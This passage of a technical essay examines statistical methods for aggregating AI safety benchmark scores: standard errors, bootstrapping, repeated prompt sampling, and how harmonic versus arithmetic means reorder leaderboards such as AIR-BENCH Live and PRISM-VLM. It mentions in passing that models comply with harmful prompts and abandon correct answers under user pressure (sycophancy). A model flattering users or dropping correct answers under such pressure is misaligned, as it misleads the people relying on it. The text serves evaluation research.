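A small error in a subgroup's score moves the average by that error times the derivative of the average. If the errors in different subgroups are independent, their squares add up:

$$\mathrm{SE}(M_p)^2 \approx \sum_i \left[ \frac{1}{n}\left( \frac{x_i}{M_p} \right)^{p-1} \right]^2 \frac{x_i(1-x_i)}{m_i}.$$

This is the delta method, which *ATLAS* also uses for its harmonic mean. *Reducing Variance with Sample Allocation Based on Expected Response Rates* (2020) states the general theorem, which requires the average to be differentiable at the true scores. The theorem doesn't cover the lowest score when two subgroups tie for last, because the minimum isn't differentiable there.

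The table gives the standard errors for the four models, where D scores 0.90, 0.90 and 0.78, with 100 prompts per subgroup.

| Model | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.017 | 0.023 | 0.030 |
| B | 0.019 | 0.022 | 0.026 |
| C | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| D | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.021 |

Model A has the smallest standard error under the arithmetic mean and the largest under the harmonic mean. Its score in the third subgroup, 0.60, has a standard error of 0.049. The arithmetic mean multiplies that error by 0.33 and the harmonic mean by 0.61, so this subgroup accounts for 99% of the variance of A's harmonic mean. Doubling the number of prompts in this subgroup would cut the harmonic mean's standard error from 0.030 to 0.021, while doubling them in the other two subgroups would barely change it.

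Model A leads model C by 0.030 under the arithmetic mean but trails it by 0.016 under the harmonic mean. If the two models' errors are independent, the standard errors of these differences are 0.028 and 0.037, so neither lead is reliable. If the leads stayed the same size, they would reach the conventional threshold of 1.96 standard errors with about 320 prompts per subgroup for the arithmetic mean and about 2,000 for the harmonic mean.

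When two models answer the same prompts, their errors aren't independent, because a prompt that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. Comparing the models prompt by prompt cancels some of this shared noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions. Two models scoring near 50% have to differ by 11 points to be distinguishable if they are treated as independent, by 8 if they are compared question by question, and by 2 to 4 if each model's score on a question is also averaged over many attempts.

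Pairing doesn't make the comparison of A and C reliable. Even if their failures overlapped as much as possible, the standard errors of the differences would still be 0.022 and 0.031.

Standard errors are also least reliable near 1, where safety scores usually lie. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) points out that the estimated error falls to zero when a model gets every question right, so a perfect score on 25 prompts would look certain. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives the paper recommends, runs from 0.87 to 1 in that case. The paper also argues that a large benchmark made of distinct subtasks should count as several small ones, so 1,200 prompts split evenly across 12 hazard categories provide only 100 for estimating each category's score.

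### Resampling the prompts

The bootstrap avoids the algebra and can handle the dominance test as well as the means. PRISM-VLM uses a paired version. For safety scores, the procedure is:

1. In each subgroup, draw prompts at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original test. Use the same draw for every model.
2. Recompute each model's subgroup scores, with the same rule for zeros every time.
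3. Recompute the three means, rank the models under each, and rerun the dominance test.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and report how often each order and each case of dominance occurs.

Resampling within subgroups keeps their sizes fixed. If a prompt has several paraphrases, translations or repeated responses, they should stay together in every draw, because they aren't independent evidence. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions for this reason. When the subgroups are languages and every prompt appears in all of them, each draw of prompts should be used for all the languages. Ignoring these dependencies can make the estimated errors far too small. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, standard errors that account for repeated sampling of the same item can be more than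 three times as large as the usual ones.

If the four models' errors were independent, the normal approximation suggests that A would lead C in about 86% of resamples under the arithmetic mean, and C would lead A in about 67% under the harmonic mean. D would dominate A in only about half of the resamples, because the two have equal totals, but it would still lead A in about three quarters under the geometric mean and 88% under the harmonic mean. An evaluator who eliminates a model for being dominated should therefore check how often the dominance recurs across resamples.

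The evaluator should resample prompts only when the claim extends beyond the prompts in the test. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST, February 2026) distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. For benchmark accuracy, the evaluator should keep the prompts fixed and resample the repeated responses to each one. Generalized accuracy requires varying the prompts too, which makes the intervals wider. Most safety claims are about generalized accuracy, because they are meant to cover more than, for example, the 100 fraud prompts in the test.

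If a model scored 0 or 1 in a subgroup, every bootstrap resample repeats that score. Bowyer and colleagues found that, in small samples, bootstrap intervals contain the true value less often than they should, including for the F1 score, which is a harmonic mean of two proportions. For a subgroup with $k$ safe responses to $m$ prompts, they recommend drawing the score from a Beta distribution with parameters $1 + k$ and $1 + m - k$. After 0 safe responses to 25 prompts, these draws average 0.037 and are never exactly zero. The simple version of this method ignores pairing, so its intervals for differences are usually too wide, but it is a better choice than the bootstrap for subgroups with a few dozen prompts.

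Leaderboards also need a correction for the number of comparisons. With 26 models there are 325 pairs, and about 16 would differ at the usual 5% level even if all the models were equally safe. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six models on 1,497 shared questions and found that claims about which of two models ranked higher held up only after the analysis accounted for both pairing and the number of comparisons.

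### Asking the same prompt many times

A model can refuse a prompt once and comply the next time. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested four small open models on 876 harmful prompts, running each prompt 20 times per model with different random seeds and temperatures (temperature sets how random the responses are). Each response was labeled as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts got more than one label. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the prompt's majority label 92.5% of the time.

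The share of unstable prompts varied by harm category. In Llama's responses, 89% of the copyright prompts were highly unstable, compared with 22% of the hacking prompts and none of the 15 self-harm prompts. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword, so the categories are rough, but the differences are large. Repeating prompts is likely to make some subgroups' scores much more reliable while helping others less.

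More responses make an average more precise, but they don't systematically raise or lower it. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, tested two small models on 5,694 prompts from AIR-Bench, a benchmark based on regulations and company policies. They ran each prompt 5 times, then 150 times in a separate run.

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
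|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses, 5 runs | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe responses, 150 runs | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts that failed at least once, 5 runs | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts that failed at least once, 150 runs | 1,554 | 290 |

In the longer run, the share of unsafe responses barely changed, but the number of prompts known to fail doubled for one model and more than tripled for the other. Of the prompts that Qwen had answered safely in all five earlier attempts, 16% failed at least once. A prompt that fails 1% of the time has a 95% chance of producing no failures in 5 independent attempts, but only a 22% chance in 150.

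An earlier paper, Broadwater (2026), *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, reported that failure probabilities themselves rise with the number of samples and that models change rank as a result. The first claim is doubtful, both because of the later data and because the expected share of unsafe responses does not depend on how many responses an evaluator collects. The earlier results used three responses per prompt, so some of the changes in rank may be noise.

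The effect of testing each prompt only a few times depends on how the safety score is defined. If the score is the share of responses that are safe, a few responses per prompt give a noisy but unbiased estimate. If a prompt counts as safe only when every response to it is safe, the score falls as the number of responses per prompt rises. Qwen's would drop from 0.86 to 0.73 and Gemma's from 0.99 to 0.95. Scores of the second kind are comparable only between models that answered each prompt the same number of times.

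On a fixed budget, new prompts improve the estimate of an average more than repeats do, because they reduce both the noise in the responses and the noise from the choice of prompts. Repeats are useful when good prompts are scarce or when the aim is to find rare failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) notes that test sets contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions. None of the three means would reveal much about rare failures, because if one of three subgroups has a true score of 0.97 instead of the observed 1.00, the mean changes by only about 0.01.

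More repetitions do not correct a biased grader. In Broadwater and Broadwater's check of 200 responses, the automated judge agreed with a human rater 80% of the time and missed about a quarter of the failures the human found. Resampling treats the judge's labels as correct, so its intervals do not account for this error.

Broadwater and Broadwater also trained a model to predict which apparently safe prompts would fail later. The 10% it ranked as riskiest contained 25% of Qwen's hidden failures and 19% of Gemma's. Testers can use a method like this to find failures with fewer tests, but they should keep the results out of the subgroup scores. Otherwise, the model they searched most would get an unfairly low average.

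## What published evaluations do and how far their rankings move

Many published safety evaluations use a plain arithmetic mean. Two exceptions are SHARP, which multiplies safety values across harm categories, and Jigsaw's toxicity competition, which uses a power mean with an exponent of −5. When a model's rank changes a lot between the arithmetic and harmonic means, the cause is usually one or two very low scores.

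### How evaluators combine their scores

*DeepSight* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) ranks 14 language models by their average safety rate across all text datasets. The datasets include HarmBench (harmful requests) and MedHallu (medical hallucinations), so the average mixes quite different kinds of failure. The models fall into four tiers. The second covers averages of 0.74 to 0.76 and the third 0.71 to 0.74, so a change of 0.02 or 0.03 can move a model to another tier.

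Scores on the six risk categories vary much more. The leading models often exceed 0.85 on social and ethical safety, while some models in the lowest tier score 0.48 on "model algorithm safety". If one model's scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.85, switching from the arithmetic to the harmonic mean could put it behind a rival whose arithmetic mean was up to 5 points lower. A 5-point gap is wider than either of the middle tiers.

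*AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade and colleagues, 2026) updates the regulation-based prompts that Broadwater and Broadwater used for repeated sampling. It covers 335 risks, with two prompts per risk in each of four languages, for a total of 2,680 responses per model. A language model scores each response 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial or evasive answer and 0 for full compliance. The paper reports an average for each of 43 broader categories and an overall score.

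That overall score appears to pool all the responses; it isn't the mean of the 43 category averages. Weighting the categories equally changes the order of two pairs. Kimi K2 then scores 0.577 against Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.564, although its published overall score is lower (0.58 against 0.60). DeepSeek R1 also moves ahead of DeepSeek V3.2.

HiveTrace uses the harmonic and geometric means on its leaderboard of guardrails, which are filters that label text as safe or harmful. For each dataset, it takes the harmonic mean of the share of harmful text a guardrail catches and the share of safe text it allows. It then takes the harmonic mean of these scores within each family of datasets, such as jailbreak tests, and finally the geometric mean across families.

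The harmonic mean is well justified at the first step, which combines a filter's rate of catching attacks with its rate of passing safe text. A filter that blocks everything catches every attack but passes no safe text, so its arithmetic mean is 0.5 and its harmonic mean is 0. In a less extreme case, a filter that catches 95% of attacks and passes 60% of safe text has the same arithmetic mean, 0.775, as one with rates of 80% and 75%, but their harmonic means are 0.735 and 0.774.

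The last step takes a geometric mean across families, which penalizes low scores less than the harmonic mean used within each family. If a guardrail has dataset scores of 0.90, 0.90 and 0.30 in one family and 0.90 throughout another, its family scores are 0.54 and 0.90, and its final score is 0.697. A harmonic mean across families would give 0.675, and arithmetic means at both steps would give 0.80. HiveTrace says it chose the geometric mean because it penalizes imbalance "more strongly". It does so compared with the arithmetic mean, but the harmonic mean penalizes imbalance more than either.

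HiveTrace's formula for the final score covers only families with scores above zero, and HiveTrace doesn't explain in its methodology what happens to the rest. If the leaderboard left them out, a guardrail could raise its final score by failing a family completely. HiveTrace also publishes no sample sizes or confidence intervals, and it warns that small differences in rank may not be statistically significant.

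### What happened when researchers changed the mean

Three projects that use the harmonic mean publish enough data to show what their rankings would be under the arithmetic mean, though none is purely a safety benchmark. *ATLAS* tests how models handle long texts, *PRISM-VLM* tests small models that read images, and *ProMoral-Bench* compares prompting strategies on moral judgment and resistance to jailbreaks.

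The table compares each harmonic ranking with the arithmetic one. Spearman's correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical. It depends on the squares of the items' changes in rank, so it can be converted to a typical change in rank (the root mean square), which is easier to interpret.

| Project | What the mean combines | Items ranked | Spearman correlation | Typical shift in places | Largest shift |
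|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ProMoral-Bench* | 2 scores | 10 strategies | 0.988 | 0.45 | 1 |
| *ATLAS* | 3 category averages | 26 models | 0.995 | 0.75 | 3 |
| *PRISM-VLM* | 7 scores | 42 models | 0.972 | 2.9 | 10 |

All three correlations are close to 1, but the typical shift in *PRISM-VLM* is nearly four times that in *ATLAS*. A high rank correlation is weak evidence that the choice of mean is harmless when the pool is large, because most pairs of models are then far apart under any mean.

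*ProMoral-Bench* scores strategies on moral competence and safety robustness. Only one pair of strategies changes places when the harmonic mean of the two scores replaces the arithmetic mean. First-Principles scores 0.845 for moral competence and 0.348 for safety robustness, while Value-Grounded scores 0.686 and 0.396. First-Principles leads on the arithmetic mean, 0.597 to 0.541, but trails on the harmonic mean, 0.493 to 0.502.

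The project also ranks four models. The harmonic mean puts DeepSeek V3.1 ahead of Claude Sonnet 4, 0.655 to 0.653. The arithmetic mean reverses their order by a similar margin, and the paper found no significant difference between the two models. Changing the weights has a larger effect. Claude falls from third place to fourth when safety robustness counts for more than competence, and rises to second when competence counts for more.

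The rankings in *ATLAS* move little because it applies the harmonic mean only after combining tests within categories. It takes arithmetic means within two categories, basic operations and applications, and combines two tests of realistic tasks in a third. Low scores on single tests therefore have little effect when the harmonic mean combines the three category averages. For example, on texts of up to a million tokens, GPT-5.2 scores 98.0 on learning from examples and 30.5 on question answering. *ATLAS* averages these scores arithmetically within the applications category. The arithmetic mean of the pair is 64.2, while the harmonic mean is 46.5.

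Model rankings on basic operations and on applications are also correlated (Spearman correlation of 0.74 at lengths up to 128,000 tokens), so models that do well on one usually do well on the other. With scores correlated like this, the better model of a pair is often ahead at every position when each model's scores are sorted, in which case the choice of mean cannot reverse their order.

Other choices change this ranking more than the choice of mean does. Extending the tests from 128,000 to a million tokens moves 20 of the 26 models, seven of them by at least two places, and GPT-5.2 drops from fourth to eighth. Leaving out the retrieval test moves one model by six places, and ranking models by their lowest category average moves one by seven.

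### How one score moves models in PRISM-VLM

*PRISM-VLM* takes the harmonic mean of seven scores directly. Six cover answer quality, following instructions, resisting false premises, answering several questions at once, counting, and telling similar captions apart. The seventh, sycophancy resistance, is the share of correct answers a model keeps through three rounds of pressure from the user.

Sycophancy resistance has both features that produce reversals. It ranges from 0.011 to 0.890 across the models, while answer quality ranges only from 0.418 to 0.741. It is also nearly unrelated to the other six scores, with no correlation above 0.26 in absolute value, so models that are otherwise similar can differ widely on it. Its effective weight averages 26% in the harmonic mean, compared with 14% in the arithmetic mean.

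Gemini 2.0 Flash and its cheaper variant, Flash-Lite, show the effect. Their scores are:

| Score | Flash | Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Answer quality | 0.686 | 0.665 |
| Following instructions | 0.791 | 0.756 |
| Resisting false premises | 0.716 | 0.716 |
| Several questions at once | 0.468 | 0.437 |
| Sycophancy resistance | 0.314 | 0.422 |
| Counting | 0.573 | 0.551 |
| Telling captions apart | 0.900 | 0.876 |
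| **Arithmetic mean** | **0.635** | 0.632 |
| **Harmonic mean** | 0.570 | **0.591** |

Flash scores higher than Flash-Lite on five measures, the same on one and lower only on sycophancy resistance. That score has 41% of the effective weight in Flash's harmonic mean, enough to outweigh its lead on the other five and rank it below Flash-Lite. The choice of test items is unlikely to explain this ranking, since the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap (0.561 to 0.578 for Flash and 0.585 to 0.598 for Flash-Lite).

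The score may not measure sycophancy at all. In the first two rounds, the user only expresses doubt or asks the model to think again. The user doesn't suggest a specific wrong answer until the third round, and the test stops as soon as the model changes its answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 scores 0.078, but it abandons 69% of its correct answers in the first two rounds, before the user has suggested a wrong one. This is instability, which may be a serious fault, but it isn't the same as adopting a user's mistake.

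The paper therefore estimates a range for sycophancy proper. The upper figure counts every answer, including those the model had already dropped, as a pass unless the model adopts the suggested mistake. The lower figure uses only the answers that remained in the third round. Substituting each figure into Claude Haiku 4.5's scores gives the following means.

| Sycophancy resistance | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean |
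|---|---|---|
| 0.078 (published score) | 0.553 | 0.305 |
| 0.286 (lower figure) | 0.583 | 0.514 |
| 0.776 (upper figure) | 0.653 | 0.614 |

The upper figure doubles the harmonic mean but raises the arithmetic mean by less than a fifth. Even the lower figure raises the harmonic mean by 21 points. An evaluator who uses the harmonic mean therefore needs to be much surer of what the lowest score measures than one who uses the arithmetic mean. When the paper substitutes the upper figures for all 42 models, the new ranking has a Spearman correlation of 0.88 with the original. Defining one score differently changes the ranking more than switching from the harmonic to the arithmetic mean, which gives a correlation of 0.972.

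The paper argues for the harmonic mean because its ranking is the hardest to predict from answer quality alone. That ranking's correlation with answer quality is 0.79, compared with 0.87 for the arithmetic mean. The lower correlation shows that the harmonic mean reflects something besides answer quality, but not that this is useful, since a badly measured seventh score would also lower the correlation. The paper acknowledges that it hasn't tested whether its rankings predict how models perform in use.

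### A reversal between safety categories

*Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025) covers ten safety domains and found an average score of 73.2%. It includes a table of each model's average, lowest and highest domain scores. Two of the models, both now outdated, illustrate a clear reversal in ranking.

| Model | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
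| Mistral Small | 70.3 | 9.1 | 90.9 |
| Grok 3 | 68.7 | 40.9 | 95.5 |

These figures don't determine the harmonic means, but they limit them enough to settle the order. Mistral Small's ten scores add up to 703. One of them is 9.1, so the other nine average 77.1. The harmonic mean is highest if those nine are all equal, which gives

$$\mathrm{HM} \le \frac{10}{\frac{1}{9.1} + \frac{9}{77.1}} = 44.1.$$

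For Grok 3, the harmonic mean is lowest if every score sits at one end of the range. The earlier inequality for scores between $a$ and $b$ then gives

$$\mathrm{HM} \ge \frac{ab}{a + b - \mathrm{AM}} = \frac{40.9 \times 95.5}{40.9 + 95.5 - 68.7} = 57.7.$$

Grok 3 is therefore ahead by at least 13 points on the harmonic mean. The same two extreme cases put Mistral Small's geometric mean at 62.3 or lower and Grok 3's at 63.0 or higher, so that ranking reverses too. Mistral Large 2 averages 69.7 with a lowest score of 13.6, so its harmonic mean is at most 52.1 and it also falls behind Grok 3 on that measure. Its geometric mean could be above or below Grok 3's.

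The evidence about the models is much weaker than the arithmetic. Contreras started with 25 prompts per domain and discarded 24 of the 250 because the automated grader had applied the policies inconsistently. That left about 22 per domain, so Mistral Small's score of 9.1% means two safe responses out of 22. If it had given four, its average would have risen by only 0.9 points, but the upper limit on its harmonic mean would have risen to 58.2. The published figures would then no longer guarantee that Grok 3 was ahead.

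After correcting for multiple comparisons, Contreras found no significant difference between any two of the 20 models, so the 1.6-point lead in the arithmetic ranking could be due to chance. Contreras compared average scores across the ten domains and didn't directly test differences in the harmonic mean.

### Recomputing AIR-BENCH Live

The category table in *AIR-BENCH Live* has the scores needed to compute all three means and run the dominance test on more recent models. The calculations below weight the 43 categories equally and use the published two-decimal scores.

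The fourteen models form 91 pairs. The harmonic mean puts nine of these pairs in the opposite order from the arithmetic mean, and the geometric mean reverses eight. The table lists the models that account for most of these reversals, in order of their arithmetic means.

| Model | Lowest score | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.21 | 0.906 | 0.879 | 0.830 |
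| Grok 4.3 | 0.03 | 0.703 | 0.597 | 0.362 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.04 | 0.671 | 0.619 | 0.471 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0 | 0.585 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2 | 0 | 0.577 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.16 | 0.564 | 0.519 | 0.467 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.01 | 0.477 | 0.367 | 0.166 |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 aren't in the table because they score 1.00 in every category and tie for first under every mean. Filters on the companies' servers blocked every prompt before it reached either model, so these scores measure the filters.

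Seven of the reversals are due to zeros. Half of the models complied fully with every prompt in at least one category, and the resulting score of zero reduces their geometric and harmonic means to zero. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 overtake models with higher arithmetic means because they have no zeros. R1 rises from 12th place to seventh, although its lowest score is 0.01. The seven models with zeros all tie for last, although their arithmetic means range from 0.12 to 0.585.

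Replacing each zero with 0.01 breaks these ties but doesn't make the harmonic ranking more like the arithmetic one, because it restores the order of some pairs of models and reverses others. R1 falls back to ninth place, while Kimi K2, which has three zeros, drops below several models that it beats on the arithmetic mean. At least 11 pairs then have opposite orders under the two means.

The remaining reversals involve Grok 4.3. Llama 3.3 overtakes it on the geometric and harmonic means, and Gemini 2.5 Pro overtakes it on the harmonic mean. Grok is stronger than Llama in most categories. For example, it scores 0.82 on fraud and 0.94 on misinformation, while Llama scores 0.72 and 0.38. But Grok scores 0.03 on erotic content and 0.06 on monetized sexual content, where Llama scores 0.41 and 0.31.

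The two sexual categories have 89% of the effective weight in Grok's harmonic mean. In Llama's, automated decision-making, where it scores 0.04, has 84% of the weight. Because these scores are so low, the harmonic ranking depends mostly on how Grok handles sexual content and how Llama handles automated decisions, and very little on the rest of the 43 categories. Without the two sexual categories, Grok leads on the harmonic mean by 0.597 to 0.478.

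The comparison also depends on very few responses. Every score for erotic content is a multiple of 1/32, which is consistent with 16 responses and half credit for partial answers. Grok's 0.03 would then mean that it gave one partial answer and complied fully in the other 15 cases. Three more refusals would raise its harmonic mean to 0.478, ahead of both Llama and Gemini, but would add less than half a point to its arithmetic mean.

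An evaluator may also doubt that this category should decide a safety ranking. *AIR-BENCH Live* takes its risks from laws and company policies, and companies differ on whether adults may ask for erotic fiction. A model whose developer permits it will score low in this category because of that policy. Under the arithmetic mean, this can lower the model's overall score by at most 1/43 of the total, but under the harmonic mean it can determine the model's rank.

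In 72 of the 91 pairs, one model dominates the other, so none of the three means can reverse their order. Many of these comparisons are lopsided, because the top three models dominate everything below them and every other model dominates Mistral Large. Among the ten models in between, one model dominates the other in 27 of the 45 pairs.

The other 19 pairs break down as follows:

| Result | Pairs |
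|---|---|
| Tied in every category (GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8) | 1 |
| Opposite orders on the arithmetic and harmonic means | 9 |
| Both harmonic means are zero | 8 |
| Same order on all three means | 1 |

Rounding could reverse the order of the last pair, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Llama's harmonic mean is only 0.004 higher, and its score of 0.04 on automated decision-making could be a rounded 0.0375, which would put Gemini ahead. Rounding could also change the dominance results. GPT-4o narrowly fails to dominate Gemini 2.5 Flash because its ten lowest scores sum to 1.46 and Flash's sum to 1.47.

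The choice of languages changes the arithmetic ranking almost as much as switching to the harmonic mean. *AIR-BENCH Live* also reports overall scores for the English prompts alone, and six pairs of models reverse order between those scores and the scores across all four languages. Four of these pairs include Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scores 0.65 in English but 0.53 overall and so drops below Llama 3.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and GPT-4o. Apart from the reversals that zeros cause, the harmonic mean reverses only two pairs and the geometric mean only one.
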